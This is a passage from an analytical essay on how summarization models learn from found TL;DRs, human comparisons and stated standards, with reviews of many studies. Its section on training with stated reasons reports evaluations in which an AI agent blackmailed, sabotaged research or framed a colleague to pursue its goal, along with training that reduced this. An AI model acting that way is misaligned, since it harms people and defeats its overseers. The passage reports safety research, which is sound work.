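The feedback model did much better than the imitation model trained on Reddit. It almost matched a model of the same size trained on news, and its summaries were only a little over half as long. OpenAI concluded that the feedback model had learned something general about how to summarize. But labelers most liked the first three sentences of the article, which can be copied without a language model. Length explains part of that result, and the bullet points were also a weak standard, since their writers often assumed that readers had seen the headline. OpenAI reports that the feedback model beats the bullet points after adjusting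 for length, but few of its summaries were close to the bullet points in length, so this estimate relies on little direct evidence.

### The missing baseline

Each of these tests compared the models with human summaries that already existed. OpenAI cautions that these reference summaries are "not the highest possible quality" and that its models had probably not reached human level. The experiment did not include a model trained on equally costly commissioned summaries, so it shows that adding comparisons works better than imitating existing summaries alone, but not that it works better than imitating good human writing. Two later studies partly address this limitation.

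Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired experienced annotators to write ideal summaries of posts from the same Reddit data, with a limit of 48 tokens. Human evaluators preferred these summaries to the posters' own TL;DRs 72.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3.2 points. OpenAI's larger feedback model had beaten TL;DRs 70% of the time. Different people judged the two comparisons, so we can't conclude from these figures that the model wrote as well as the annotators. But careful paid writers can beat TL;DRs about as often as the model did, so its win rate is poor evidence of an advantage over good human writing.

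For each post, the annotators also chose between two model-written summaries and described the most important shortcoming of a third. A model then wrote several revisions of the criticized summary, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, on the revision that best addressed the criticism. With up to 5,000 posts, this worked at least as well as fine-tuning on the commissioned summaries. The results improved when the fine-tuned model wrote 64 summaries of each post and a reward model trained on the comparisons selected one. Evaluators preferred the selected summary to the commissioned one 50.8% of the time, effectively a tie. Using both the criticism and the comparisons worked better than using either alone.

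Wu and colleagues' book project comes closer to the missing experiment, because the labelers both wrote summaries and compared them. A book was too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers split it into passages, had the model summarize each one, and then had it summarize the summaries until one remained. On summaries of smaller sections, reinforcement learning from comparisons improved faster with additional data than imitating the labelers' summaries did. Its advantage was larger when the researchers counted hours of human time, because comparing summaries took less time than writing them.

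The difference shows in each model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, as scored by human raters. The imitation model's summary introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining her connection to the book. The feedback model's summary covers the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the killing of Osama bin Laden, but skips Obama's life before the presidency. That period takes up most of the excerpt that Wu and colleagues print from the best human summary. Model summaries matched human quality for only about 5% of books.

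This is the best evidence here that money for human data is better spent on comparisons than on commissioned writing. But Wu and colleagues first trained on commissioned summaries and typically started reinforcement learning from the best resulting model. Their result therefore supports buying comparisons once a trainer has a stock of good examples, but is little evidence on whether the examples can be skipped. The win rates are also still circular, because the project's own labelers both supplied the training data and judged the summaries.

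*Balancing the Budget* (2025) examines how to divide a fixed data budget between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, using models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For summarization, it takes its examples from the Reddit TL;DRs and its preferences from Stiennon and colleagues. Because this again tests comparisons against existing summaries, it can't show how well a model would do if the same money were spent on summaries from good writers.

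### Hired writers and prompted models

By 2022, some models could summarize a news article on request without training on a standard news-summary dataset. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared three models' summaries of 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. One model was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The others were BRIO, which was fine-tuned on existing news summaries, and T0, which was trained on many tasks, including the same news datasets.

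Three people chose the best and worst summaries of each article. The researchers deliberately gave them no definition of quality, asking only what they would like to see while browsing the web. The judges came from a crowdsourcing site, and no laboratory had taught them its own standard, so the test avoids much of the circularity in Stiennon and colleagues' win rates. By majority vote, GPT-3 wrote the best summary for 58% of the CNN articles, compared with 36% for BRIO, and for 57% of the BBC articles, compared with 30% for T0. On the BBC articles, the judges chose BRIO as the worst 56% of the time, often because its summaries were misleading or wrong. ROUGE gave the opposite ranking, with GPT-3 more than 7 points below BRIO on one version of the measure.

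The result was bad for models trained on existing news summaries, but it isn't clear how much of GPT-3's advantage came from comparisons. GPT-3 was much larger than BRIO, and Goyal and colleagues did not know exactly how OpenAI had trained it. They also thought that a model fine-tuned on a large set of high-quality summaries might still beat it. All three judges agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% at least one judge ranked the runner-up first.

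In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues paid six freelance writers $4 an article for high-quality summaries of 100 news articles, which was only enough for a test. Each summary was about 50 words long and written as if for a newsletter. Crowd workers gave the writers' summaries an average of 4.26 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.45 for the datasets' own reference summaries and 4.40 for an instruction-trained version of GPT-3. On faithfulness, scored from 0 to 1, the writers got 0.93, the references 0.64 and the model 0.98. The model's large lead over the datasets' human-written references had come mostly from the poor quality of those references.

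In direct comparisons at matched length, judges liked the writers' and the model's summaries about equally well overall, but they hardly agreed on individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the researchers asked which summary contained more facts, alpha rose to 0.32. Individual judges had stable preferences for the writers or the model, so the near-tie came from averaging over people with different preferences.

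One of the judges had also written summaries for the study. This person paraphrased heavily, copying only about 2.5 words in a row from the article on average, whereas the model copied about 12. Yet as a judge, this person preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues see a gap between what people prefer when they write and when they evaluate. If this gap is common, a model would learn different things from existing summaries than from comparisons, even when both come from the same people. The evidence here is thin, because one person judging 100 pairs could easily reach 57% by chance.

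The study also showed a model picking up faults from the examples it was given. When Zhang and colleagues put five of the BBC reference summaries in the prompt, the model's faithfulness score on BBC articles fell from 0.97 to 0.77. This is evidence against using bad examples, though not against using examples in general. They suggested that instruction-trained models did so well because of better summaries in the training data, learning from human feedback, and practice on many different tasks, but they could not say how much each contributed.

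### How model summaries compare with human ones now

Models have improved a great deal since then, but people still preferred human summaries in a large recent evaluation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 1,820 source texts in the human evaluation included Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news stories, recorded academic talks and European Union laws. Three people ranked the six summaries of each text without knowing where they came from. The human summary ranked above the model's in 66% to 90% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

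The judges rated human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but rated summaries by GPT and Claude higher on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Liu and colleagues argue that models did better in earlier studies because a single overall choice lets fluent writing make up for missing content. This is also a problem when a reward model is trained only on overall choices, because the data doesn't record whether fluency or substance decided them. But their argument doesn't fully explain the difference from earlier results, because the judges in this study also ranked the summaries overall and still put the human ones first.

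The quality of the human summaries probably matters more. Several datasets consist of found text, such as news articles about research, abstracts of scientific papers and official summaries of EU laws, written by people with professional reasons to be careful. Their success against frontier models shows that not every found summary shares the failings of TL;DRs and news bullets. The sources were also often long. Among the scientific papers, the human summaries' lead on informativeness grew from 0.18 points for the shortest third to 0.54 for the longest, so these results may be weak evidence about two-line summaries of Reddit posts.

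Liu and colleagues also commissioned 120 new summaries, partly in case the models had seen the published ones in training. The writers could spend up to two hours on each text and consult outside sources, but could not use AI. When compared with the models' summaries, the new summaries scored slightly higher on informativeness and faithfulness than the published ones had, in every dataset. With 24 summaries per dataset, the increases of 0.03 to 0.09 points are too small to show that commissioned summaries are better than published ones. But they make it unlikely that the human summaries outscored the models' because of something peculiar to the published ones.

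Of 787 applicants, 167 qualified as judges by giving ratings similar to those of experts with doctorates, and the researchers later excluded judges who drifted too far from the rest. Agreement was at least 0.70 on every quality they rated, compared with 0.07 for overall preference in Zhang and colleagues' study. The selection makes the ratings more reliable, but the results reflect a standard that most applicants did not meet. When the five models judged pairs that did not include their own summaries, they favored the human summaries even more often, in 70% to 95% of pairs. The models date from the spring of 2026, and in the main test they wrote each summary in a single attempt. Asking them to reason first or correct a draft narrowed the human lead on faithfulness but did not remove it.

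Differences in style between human and model summaries have lasted through several generations of models. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries used more varied vocabulary and rearranged the source more freely. *Not too long do read* (2025), which examines very short summaries of scientific papers, found that human summaries shared less wording with the papers' abstracts than model summaries did. By several measures, human summaries of the same paper were also more similar to one another than to model summaries. This suggests that human writers share habits that models have not fully picked up, but it cannot show whether those habits help readers.

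Specialist readers may find expert-written summaries only slightly better than AI ones. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared experts' answers to ten questions with summaries by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the last two of which were already old models. The experts' summaries came first in 52% of responses and scored slightly higher overall, though not on every measure. Sonnet's summaries were comparable. Specialists identified the human summary 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. One specialist identified the expert's summary but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

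## The cases for combining the sources and for stating the standard first

A trainer can treat an author's TL;DR and a labeler's choice as two imperfect signs of a single underlying standard, and infer that standard from both instead of relying on only one. Another option is to decide what the summary is for before collecting either kind of data, because a good summary for one purpose may be a bad one for another.

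### Writing and judging as choices

The case for combining the sources comes from research on robots. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan note that people reveal what they want in many ways, such as demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts at it, or switching the robot off. They model all of these as choices by someone who usually, but not always, picks the better option. Let C be the set of options and r(c) the worth of option c by the person's own standard. The probability that the person chooses c is

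P(c) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses well. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time.

In a comparison, C contains only the two summaries shown, and the formula becomes σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))). When β = 1, this is the probability that Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model to predict. Anyone who uses such a reward model already accepts this account of how people judge.

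The formula also covers found summaries, because a writer picks one TL;DR out of all those they might have written, although nobody recorded that set. Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the writer chooses from far more options than a researcher could show on a screen, but a researcher who guesses those options wrongly may draw the wrong conclusion about the writer's standard.

The larger set can teach things that a comparison can't. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the choice shows how the person feels about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstrated route shows both, since the person could have ended up somewhere else. Similarly, both models' summaries of the beach post left out the young man's three-year relationship, so comparing them couldn't show whether it mattered.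 His own TL;DR partly kept it, which is some evidence that it did.

### Guessing what the author could have written

The young man also left out the festival where he met the girl. What we can learn from this depends on what we assume about how he chose. Suppose that mentioning the festival makes a summary either one point worse or one point better, and that he considered both versions. With β = 1, he would leave it out 73% of the time if it makes the summary worse and 27% of the time if it makes it better, so the omission is 2.7 times as likely if the festival isn't worth mentioning. If he was in a hurry and β was only 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. If mentioning the festival never occurred to him, C contains only the version without it. The formula then gives that version a probability of 1 whatever his standard is, so the omission is no evidence about his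 standard.

The inferred values also depend on whether near-identical wordings count as separate options, even when the writers' behavior is the same. Suppose people who write such posts use a vivid TL;DR half the time and a plain one the other half. A researcher who puts two options in C, vivid and plain, would conclude that they are equally good. But a plain summary might have ten trivially different wordings. A researcher who counts those as ten options, and the vivid summary as one, would conclude that the vivid one is better by log 10, or about 2.3 points, because it was chosen half the time against ten alternatives.

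### A test of the formula

This odd result arises because the sum over C cancels when we divide one option's probability by another's, so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Choice theorists call this property Luce's axiom, after R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. The usual counterexample involves a commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. If the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the formula predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, though most people would expect the commuter to still drive half the time and split the other trips between the two buses.

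Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous chatbot answers (*Similar Models, Broken Odds*). If each chatbot has a single score, the scores determine how often each should beat any other. Votes between two versions of the same chatbot were more one-sided than the scores implied, with log-odds 1.37 times as large, which turns a predicted 70% win rate into about 76%. A likely reason is that near-copies share most of their features, so voters compare them on the few details that differ.

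Votes between two answers can't show what happens when a third one appears, so Bakshi and colleagues had four language models choose among sets of three answers. When one answer was a near-copy of another, it took votes mainly from that other answer, as the bus example predicts. But the effect was small, a shift of 0.10 in the log-odds. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift was 0.03, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

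They also tested summaries, using 177,467 comparisons from the data that Stiennon and colleagues released. When both summaries came from the same model, the log-odds were 1.17 times as large as the scores implied, with a 95% interval from 1.08 to 1.24. Two further results count against this being the same effect as in Chatbot Arena. The multiplier was only 1.02 in the training comparisons alone, and it fell as the summaries became more similar, the opposite of the Chatbot Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive. Even if the 1.17 is real, it would only raise a predicted 62% to 64%, so the formula seems good enough for comparing two summaries. It is much less reliable for found summaries, because the researcher has to invent a set of alternatives that is bound to be full of near-copies.

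### Adding up the evidence

If the pieces of evidence are independent once the standard is known, their probabilities multiply. Suppose two labelers, each with β = 1, both choose a version that mentions the festival. Each choice counts 2.7 to 1 in favor of mentioning it. The hurried author's omission also counts, but only 1.2 to 1 against, because he was careless. Together, the three pieces of evidence give odds of about 6 to 1 in favor.

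Jeon and colleagues also had a simulated learner select whichever type of feedback would be most informative. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the learner had little information, and comparisons were best later, for refining what it had learned. Stiennon and colleagues followed the same order, using TL;DRs first and labelers' choices second, though the Reddit users who wrote the TL;DRs weren't trying to teach summarization the way a demonstrator deliberately teaches a robot.

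### How standard training already mixes the two

Training with a KL penalty also combines the sources, by a rule that takes a little algebra to see. The penalty's weight is also written β, but it is a different number from the β in the choice formula. For a single post, the policy π tries to make this average as large as possible:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

The sum runs over all possible summaries y, r is the reward model's score, and π₀ is the imitation model. Now define a new set of probabilities,

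π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the first formula, π₀ cancels and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the best possible policy is π*, which is the imitation model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

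Take a post with three possible summaries. The imitation model favors A, and the reward model favors C.

| Summary | Imitation model's probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the three products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives the probabilities in the table. B is the most likely summary, although it ranks first in neither source. Halving β squares each exponential, which makes C the most likely by a wide margin.

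Found summaries therefore supply the starting range of possibilities. If the imitation model gives a summary no chance at all, no reward can bring it back. Comparisons then shift probability around within that range. Suppose also that authors follow the choice formula, with a standard of their own, rₐ, and a reliability βₐ, and that the model imitates them perfectly. Then log π₀(y) equals βₐrₐ(y) plus a constant, and

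log π*(y) = βₐrₐ(y) + r(y)/β + constant

The policy is following a weighted sum of the authors' standard and the labelers', with a weight of 1/β on the labelers.

Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs, so that weight was 20. Suppose authors are ten times as likely to write "terrified" as "nervous" at some point in a summary. A reward advantage of 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12, for "nervous" makes the two words equally likely, and labelers produce that advantage by preferring "nervous" just 53% of the time. Authors have much more influence over the text as a whole. If the imitation model gives each token of a 28-token summary half the probability of its counterpart in an alternative, the summary is about 268 million times less likely, and the penalty is nearly a full point of reward. In theory, then, found summaries mainly keep the policy writing fluent text that resembles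 a TL;DR, while labelers decide the details. PPO only approximates this optimum, so an actual policy may not move as far.

Jeon and colleagues' approach would set the weights by how reliably each group's choices reflect the standard. Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty for sensible engineering reasons that are unrelated to how much an author's opinion should count relative to a labeler's.

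### When the sources have different standards

The main objection to combining the sources is that they may reflect different standards. The method treats disagreement between authors and labelers as noise around a single standard. If the young man wanted sympathy and quick replies, while the labelers wanted a complete account of his post, more data would only give a more precise estimate of a compromise between the two. Summary B in the table could be such a compromise. House style also makes it doubtful that the evidence is independent, as the method assumes.

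Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that people depart from good choices in systematic ways. For example, they respond to how a question is framed and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. A system can't simply learn these errors along with the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a bias toward simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person consistently acts against their own preferences. Similarly, a set of dramatic TL;DRs could come from people who value drama or from people who exaggerate and regret it.

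A researcher could instead model authors and labelers as having separate standards. The choice formula would still work, and the data might even show where the standards differ. But the model has to write one summary, so somebody must decide whose standard it should follow, because neither data set specifies this.

### What the summary is for

Karen Spärck Jones argued in *Automatic summarising* that the idea of a general-purpose summary is "manifestly an ignis fatuus", an illusory goal. The right summary depends on what people want it for. She asks whether the circumstances of use are known in advance and what the readers already know, which may differ from what the original text's readers knew. Uses include deciding whether to read a text, replacing it, and refreshing one's memory of it.

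She works through an example in which a library service sends librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. The service can't know exactly how each librarian will use the summaries, the librarians' interests vary widely, and many won't have the original review. She therefore concludes that a summary should cover the whole review in ordinary prose, including which aspects of the book the reviewer discussed and what attitude the reviewer took. She would test the summaries by checking whether librarians make the same purchases from them as they would from the full reviews. She considers matching a human-written summary only a rough check, because the human version may not be the best one for the job.

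The ranking of the three summaries of the beach post depends on their purpose. The author's "terrified" works well for getting strangers to open the post, but his TL;DR is misleading, so it is a poor substitute for the post for someone giving advice. The feedback model's version is better for that purpose because it says that this is his first date and that he will be cycling, which affects what he can bring. The headache specialist who valued dosing ranges also had a purpose in mind. A trainer could not learn which purpose to choose by collecting another million TL;DRs or comparisons.

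People who hold this view can still use both kinds of data. They would choose the purpose first, then look for authors who wrote with that purpose or ask labelers to judge by it.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more general version of the argument. Economists and machine-learning researchers use "preference" to mean just an ordering of two options. The ordering doesn't include the reasons behind it, though people form their preferences from reasons and values. Without those reasons, a system has little basis for predicting what the same people would endorse in a new case.

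Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as the context requires, and then acts. The second step sometimes fails because the person cannot say which option is better overall. For the wedding-dress post, such a model could keep the labelers' judgments of accuracy and relevance separate, whereas a reward model combines them into one score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

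This also changes what a comparison means. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) restates their view that annotators give "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, reporting whether an output meets the criteria for a particular context rather than what the eventual users want. That fits Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, who worked from a rubric. On this reading, the researchers had largely set the standard before collecting any comparisons, which then taught a model to apply it.

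AI researchers often don't state the standard. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% did not identify a specific group whose values the model should follow. One of the more candid papers it quotes, from OpenAI, acknowledges that its method aligned a model with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

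The 82% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the sample was likely to contain many papers about preferences. The other figures depend on difficult judgments. Two annotators read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, but the average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. Still, even if the figures were off by a lot, many papers about value alignment would not say what a value is.

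### Asking people for their criteria

If preferences contain too little information about what people value, a trainer could ask people for the criteria behind them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that matters for more than getting the choice made. When you pick a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it's quiet enough for an intimate conversation could be a value, but whether it's open isn't.

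They tried this with 500 Americans, on questions to a chatbot rather than on summaries. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its answer, and turned the replies into a "values card" listing specific criteria. Participants then read short stories in which someone moved from one card's values to another's, and said whether the person had become wiser. This produced a network of 85 values with 100 links, each marking a context in which most participants thought one value wiser than another. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought the result was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

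Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their network is easier to inspect than a set of comparisons, because a comparison does not show which value led to it. They also criticize written lists of principles as too vague, citing an instruction for a model to choose the response with "the most good qualities". A values card for the beach post might set the standard that a stranger could give good advice after reading only the summary. Authors, labelers and trainers would then at least have something specific to argue about.

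The evidence for the method is limited, though. GPT-4 wrote the stories and was prompted to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect its persuasiveness. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. They also left training a model on the results for later work, and people's satisfaction with a process doesn't show that a model can learn from it.

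### Training on stated reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did train models on reasons in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested the behavior of AI agents rather than summaries. In fictional situations where Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague, it did so 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. They then produced examples in which the AI behaved well and also discussed its values and its reasons for acting as it did. Training on the best of these reduced the rate to about 3%. When they instead chose examples using the scores of a preference model, the kind of model that learns from comparisons, the rate was above 15%. They think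 the preference model was poor at recognizing good behavior in these situations.

Another data set contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on its 3 million tokens reduced misbehavior as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. In the most important step of making the data set, Claude compared each answer with the relevant section of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and revised the answer to match. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

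These results support stating a standard before producing the examples. They also suggest that a model learns more when the examples include reasons. For instance, a training summary could come with a note that it mentions the first date because the advice depends on it. Scheurer and colleagues' results with written criticism of Reddit summaries suggest the same. But the examples with reasons may have been better in other respects, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and that these methods don't replace good reinforcement learning.

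### The difficulty of stating a standard

The strongest objection to stating the standard first is that people can't state it precisely enough. Spärck Jones concedes that her factors are hard to define and that people write summaries for future uses they can't fully foresee. Even a careful account of the purpose leaves room for judgment about the summary. Kryściński and colleagues' workers still disagreed about most sentences when they had three questions to answer. People need examples or comparisons to show what the stated purpose means in particular cases, so the standard depends partly on the sources it was supposed to govern.

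A user of a current model can state a purpose in the request, which helps, but the model still needs a default for users who only ask for a summary. Whoever writes that default gains considerable power. A company could decide, and state clearly, that its summaries are for keeping people on its website. The Reddit users who wrote the four million TL;DRs have many faults, but no single user decided the purpose of them all.

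### Where the four positions part

Suppose labelers who have read the beach post prefer "a bit nervous" to the author's "terrified". Someone who trusts found summaries would keep "terrified" because the author knew how he felt, while someone who trusts comparisons would change it because the post doesn't quite support that word. Someone who wants to combine the sources would ask how reliable the author and the labelers each are. Someone who wants to state the standard first would ask whether the summary should report the post or convey its author's feelings.

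This dispute is partly about facts. Combining the sources should work well if authors' and labelers' errors are mostly random, but badly if each group errs consistently in its own direction. The case for comparisons depends on labelers noticing false statements, and the case for existing summaries depends on authors seldom making them. The positions also rest on different predictions about what happens when training pushes a model hard toward a learned score, or when the model summarizes a kind of text that neither authors nor labelers had in mind. All of them depend on this data having a real effect on a model's values, which may come largely from other training.

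The remaining disagreement is about who has the authority to say what a good summary is: the person who wrote the text, a careful reader, or whoever decides what the summary is for. Those who would combine the sources divide that authority between the writer and the reader, and so far the split has depended mostly on how a KL penalty is set.

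## Norms and biases in Reddit TL;DRs and news headlines

Anyone who trains a model on existing human summaries should know who wrote them and why. A Reddit user may write a TL;DR to get advice, and an editor may write a headline to get clicks, but both can end up in a dataset as the correct summary of a text.

| Text | Writer and readers | Pressure on the writer | What a model could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
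| Reddit TL;DR | The post's author, for strangers who may skip the post | Getting answers or a laugh, quickly | First person, questions, drama |
| Headline | A journalist or editor, for people who haven't opened the story | Winning clicks in a small space | Emotional words, withheld details |
| CNN/DailyMail bullet points | News staff, for readers who have seen the title | Adding to the title without repeating it | Leaving out the main point |
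| XSum opening sentence | Usually the article's author, for readers who may read on | Introducing the story in the BBC's style | Stock BBC phrases, one outlet's sense of what matters |

The last column lists what a model could learn, not necessarily what it does learn. A habit that is common in the training summaries can barely appear in the model's output, and a model can have biases that didn't come from its training summaries. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) adds that a slant in a summary may come from the article itself, and that in ordinary news this is difficult to separate from a slant the summarizer introduced.

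### What people use a TL;DR for

The TL;DRs that Völske and colleagues collected include requests for help and verdicts as well as true summaries. In one of their printed examples, a person putting together a travel coffee kit lists what they already own and explains their plan to stack everything together. In the TL;DR, they ask only which grinder fits inside an AeroPress, a small hand-operated coffee maker. That is all a reader who knows about grinders needs, but it conveys very little of what is in the post.

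To find TL;DRs of this kind, the researchers searched for those with both a question mark and one of 21 question words. They found 78,710, about 2% of the collection. The number of requests is probably much higher, because a TL;DR such as "need advice" contains neither. They counted a TL;DR as a true summary if it shared a noun phrase with its post, but a question can do that too. The coffee question shares "AeroPress" with its post, so it would probably pass both tests. The counts therefore don't divide the collection into separate types, and there is no count of verdicts.

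Supervised fine-tuning treats all of these summaries as equally correct. A model trained on them learns that a summary of a post may be a question, which suits an advice forum but would be strange for a report. Comparisons did not remove this norm from Stiennon and colleagues' models, and the researchers didn't want them to. Under their rubric, a good summary served the same purpose as the post, so the feedback model's summary of the beach post still asks for tips.

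Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Reddit Webis-TLDR-17*, which describes the collection, gives users some warning of this. It mentions the varied intentions and the abusive language that may remain, but its "Discussion of Biases" section is empty.

### One person's side of the story

Most TL;DR authors write about their own lives, in the first person. *Towards Summarization for Social Media* (Syed, Völske and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from someone whose boyfriend had paid for an expensive anniversary dinner. The author felt ill beforehand, ate anyway and threw up afterwards. The TL;DR calls the boyfriend amazing, admits that he doesn't know, and mentions "horrible guilt and FOMO" (fear of missing out). It leaves out that the author was already ill before the meal, which a sympathetic friend would probably emphasize. The author may have felt too guilty to see it as an excuse.

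A TL;DR written by the poster can accurately record how the poster felt but misrepresent what happened, which matters more when the post describes a quarrel. A journalist would normally write that one partner accuses the other of lying, whereas the poster simply calls the partner a liar. TL;DRs therefore give a model few examples of attribution to learn from, because people don't usually attribute their own claims to themselves. If somebody then uses the model to summarize a complaint for a manager or a judge, the missing "she says" becomes a serious bias.

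Trained models did pick up the first person. Both of Stiennon and colleagues' models wrote about the beach date as if they were the young man. But models don't copy every habit in the data. Syed and colleagues ran a competition in which five models summarized Reddit posts, and the models mostly copied wording from the posts, whereas the posters had restated their stories in new words. On a measure of how many words in a summary were absent from the post, the posters' TL;DRs scored 9.48 and the highest-scoring model scored 1.90. These models were weak by later standards, and stronger ones paraphrase easily, but the result shows why counting habits in a dataset isn't enough to predict how a model will write.

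In the competition, crowd workers rated the summaries of each post and explained their ratings. They ranked the post authors' own TL;DRs first for quality, yet 122 of the 300 explanations for those TL;DRs were negative. Syed and colleagues concluded that the author's TL;DR is not always the best summary of a post.

### The researchers' own norms

Völske and colleagues' collection covers 32,778 Reddit communities. Stiennon and colleagues' filtered training set covers 29.

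| Community | Share of training posts |
|---|---|
| r/relationships | 54.25% |
| r/AskReddit (open questions to everyone) | 13.23% |
| r/relationship_advice | 7.45% |
| r/tifu (people's accounts of their own blunders) | 6.58% |
| r/dating_advice | 2.44% |
| r/personalfinance | 1.98% |
| 23 others, from r/legaladvice to r/Cooking | About 14% |

About two thirds of the posts, including those from r/BreakUps, concern relationships, while 161 posts are about books and 114 about cooking. The imitation model therefore learned what matters in a text mostly from people describing trouble with a partner. In such posts, the couple's ages or the length of the relationship may well belong in a two-line summary. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that this domain is fairly specific, though they are somewhat reassured by how well the feedback models did on news.

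The mix of posts depends partly on Reddit and partly on how the researchers filtered it. They kept only posts from a list of communities they thought the general population could understand, which excludes communities where people write for fellow specialists. They removed posts on certain topics, including graphic sex and suicide. They also dropped the posts that most need a summary, those longer than 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), because they wouldn't fit into the model's input.

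The TL;DRs also had to pass filters on profanity and length (24 to 48 tokens). Stiennon and colleagues had noticed that TL;DRs of fewer than 16 tokens were usually poor. The narrow range also allowed a fair comparison, which required human summaries about as long as those from the feedback models.

The two examples that Völske and colleagues printed show the effect, since neither would have reached OpenAI's imitation model. One is an efficient question about a coffee grinder, but at nine words it is too short. The other is a funny TL;DR, which relies on a swear word for its humor, of a story about a plumber who sealed a cat inside a wall. It would fail because it was a comment rather than a top-level post, and perhaps also because of the swearing.

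None of these filters is unreasonable for a company that wants a polite, general summarizer. But the laboratory used them to decide which Reddit users the model would learn from, at what length and on which subjects, even though no laboratory had told those users how to write. The reward model's lower scores for the discarded TL;DRs mainly show that the researchers were consistent, because they had also trained the labelers it learned from.

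The choice of communities also affects the comparisons, because labelers compared summaries of posts from the same filtered set. Replacing authors' TL;DRs with labelers' judgments changes whose opinions the model learns from, but the posts still describe the same relationship problems.

### What clicks reward

Editors who choose headlines by measuring clicks leave unusually good evidence of what they select for. At Upworthy, an American website that grew very quickly after 2012, editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed a few of the most promising ones to visitors at random and recorded how many people clicked on each.

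In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues started with 22,743 of these tests and kept 12,448 that compared different headlines for the same story. Visitors saw the 53,699 headlines in these tests more than 205 million times and clicked them about 2.8 million times. Because each comparison involved a single story, a grim subject alone could not explain why one headline did better than another. The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and adjusted for length and complexity. They registered their hypotheses before receiving this part of the data.

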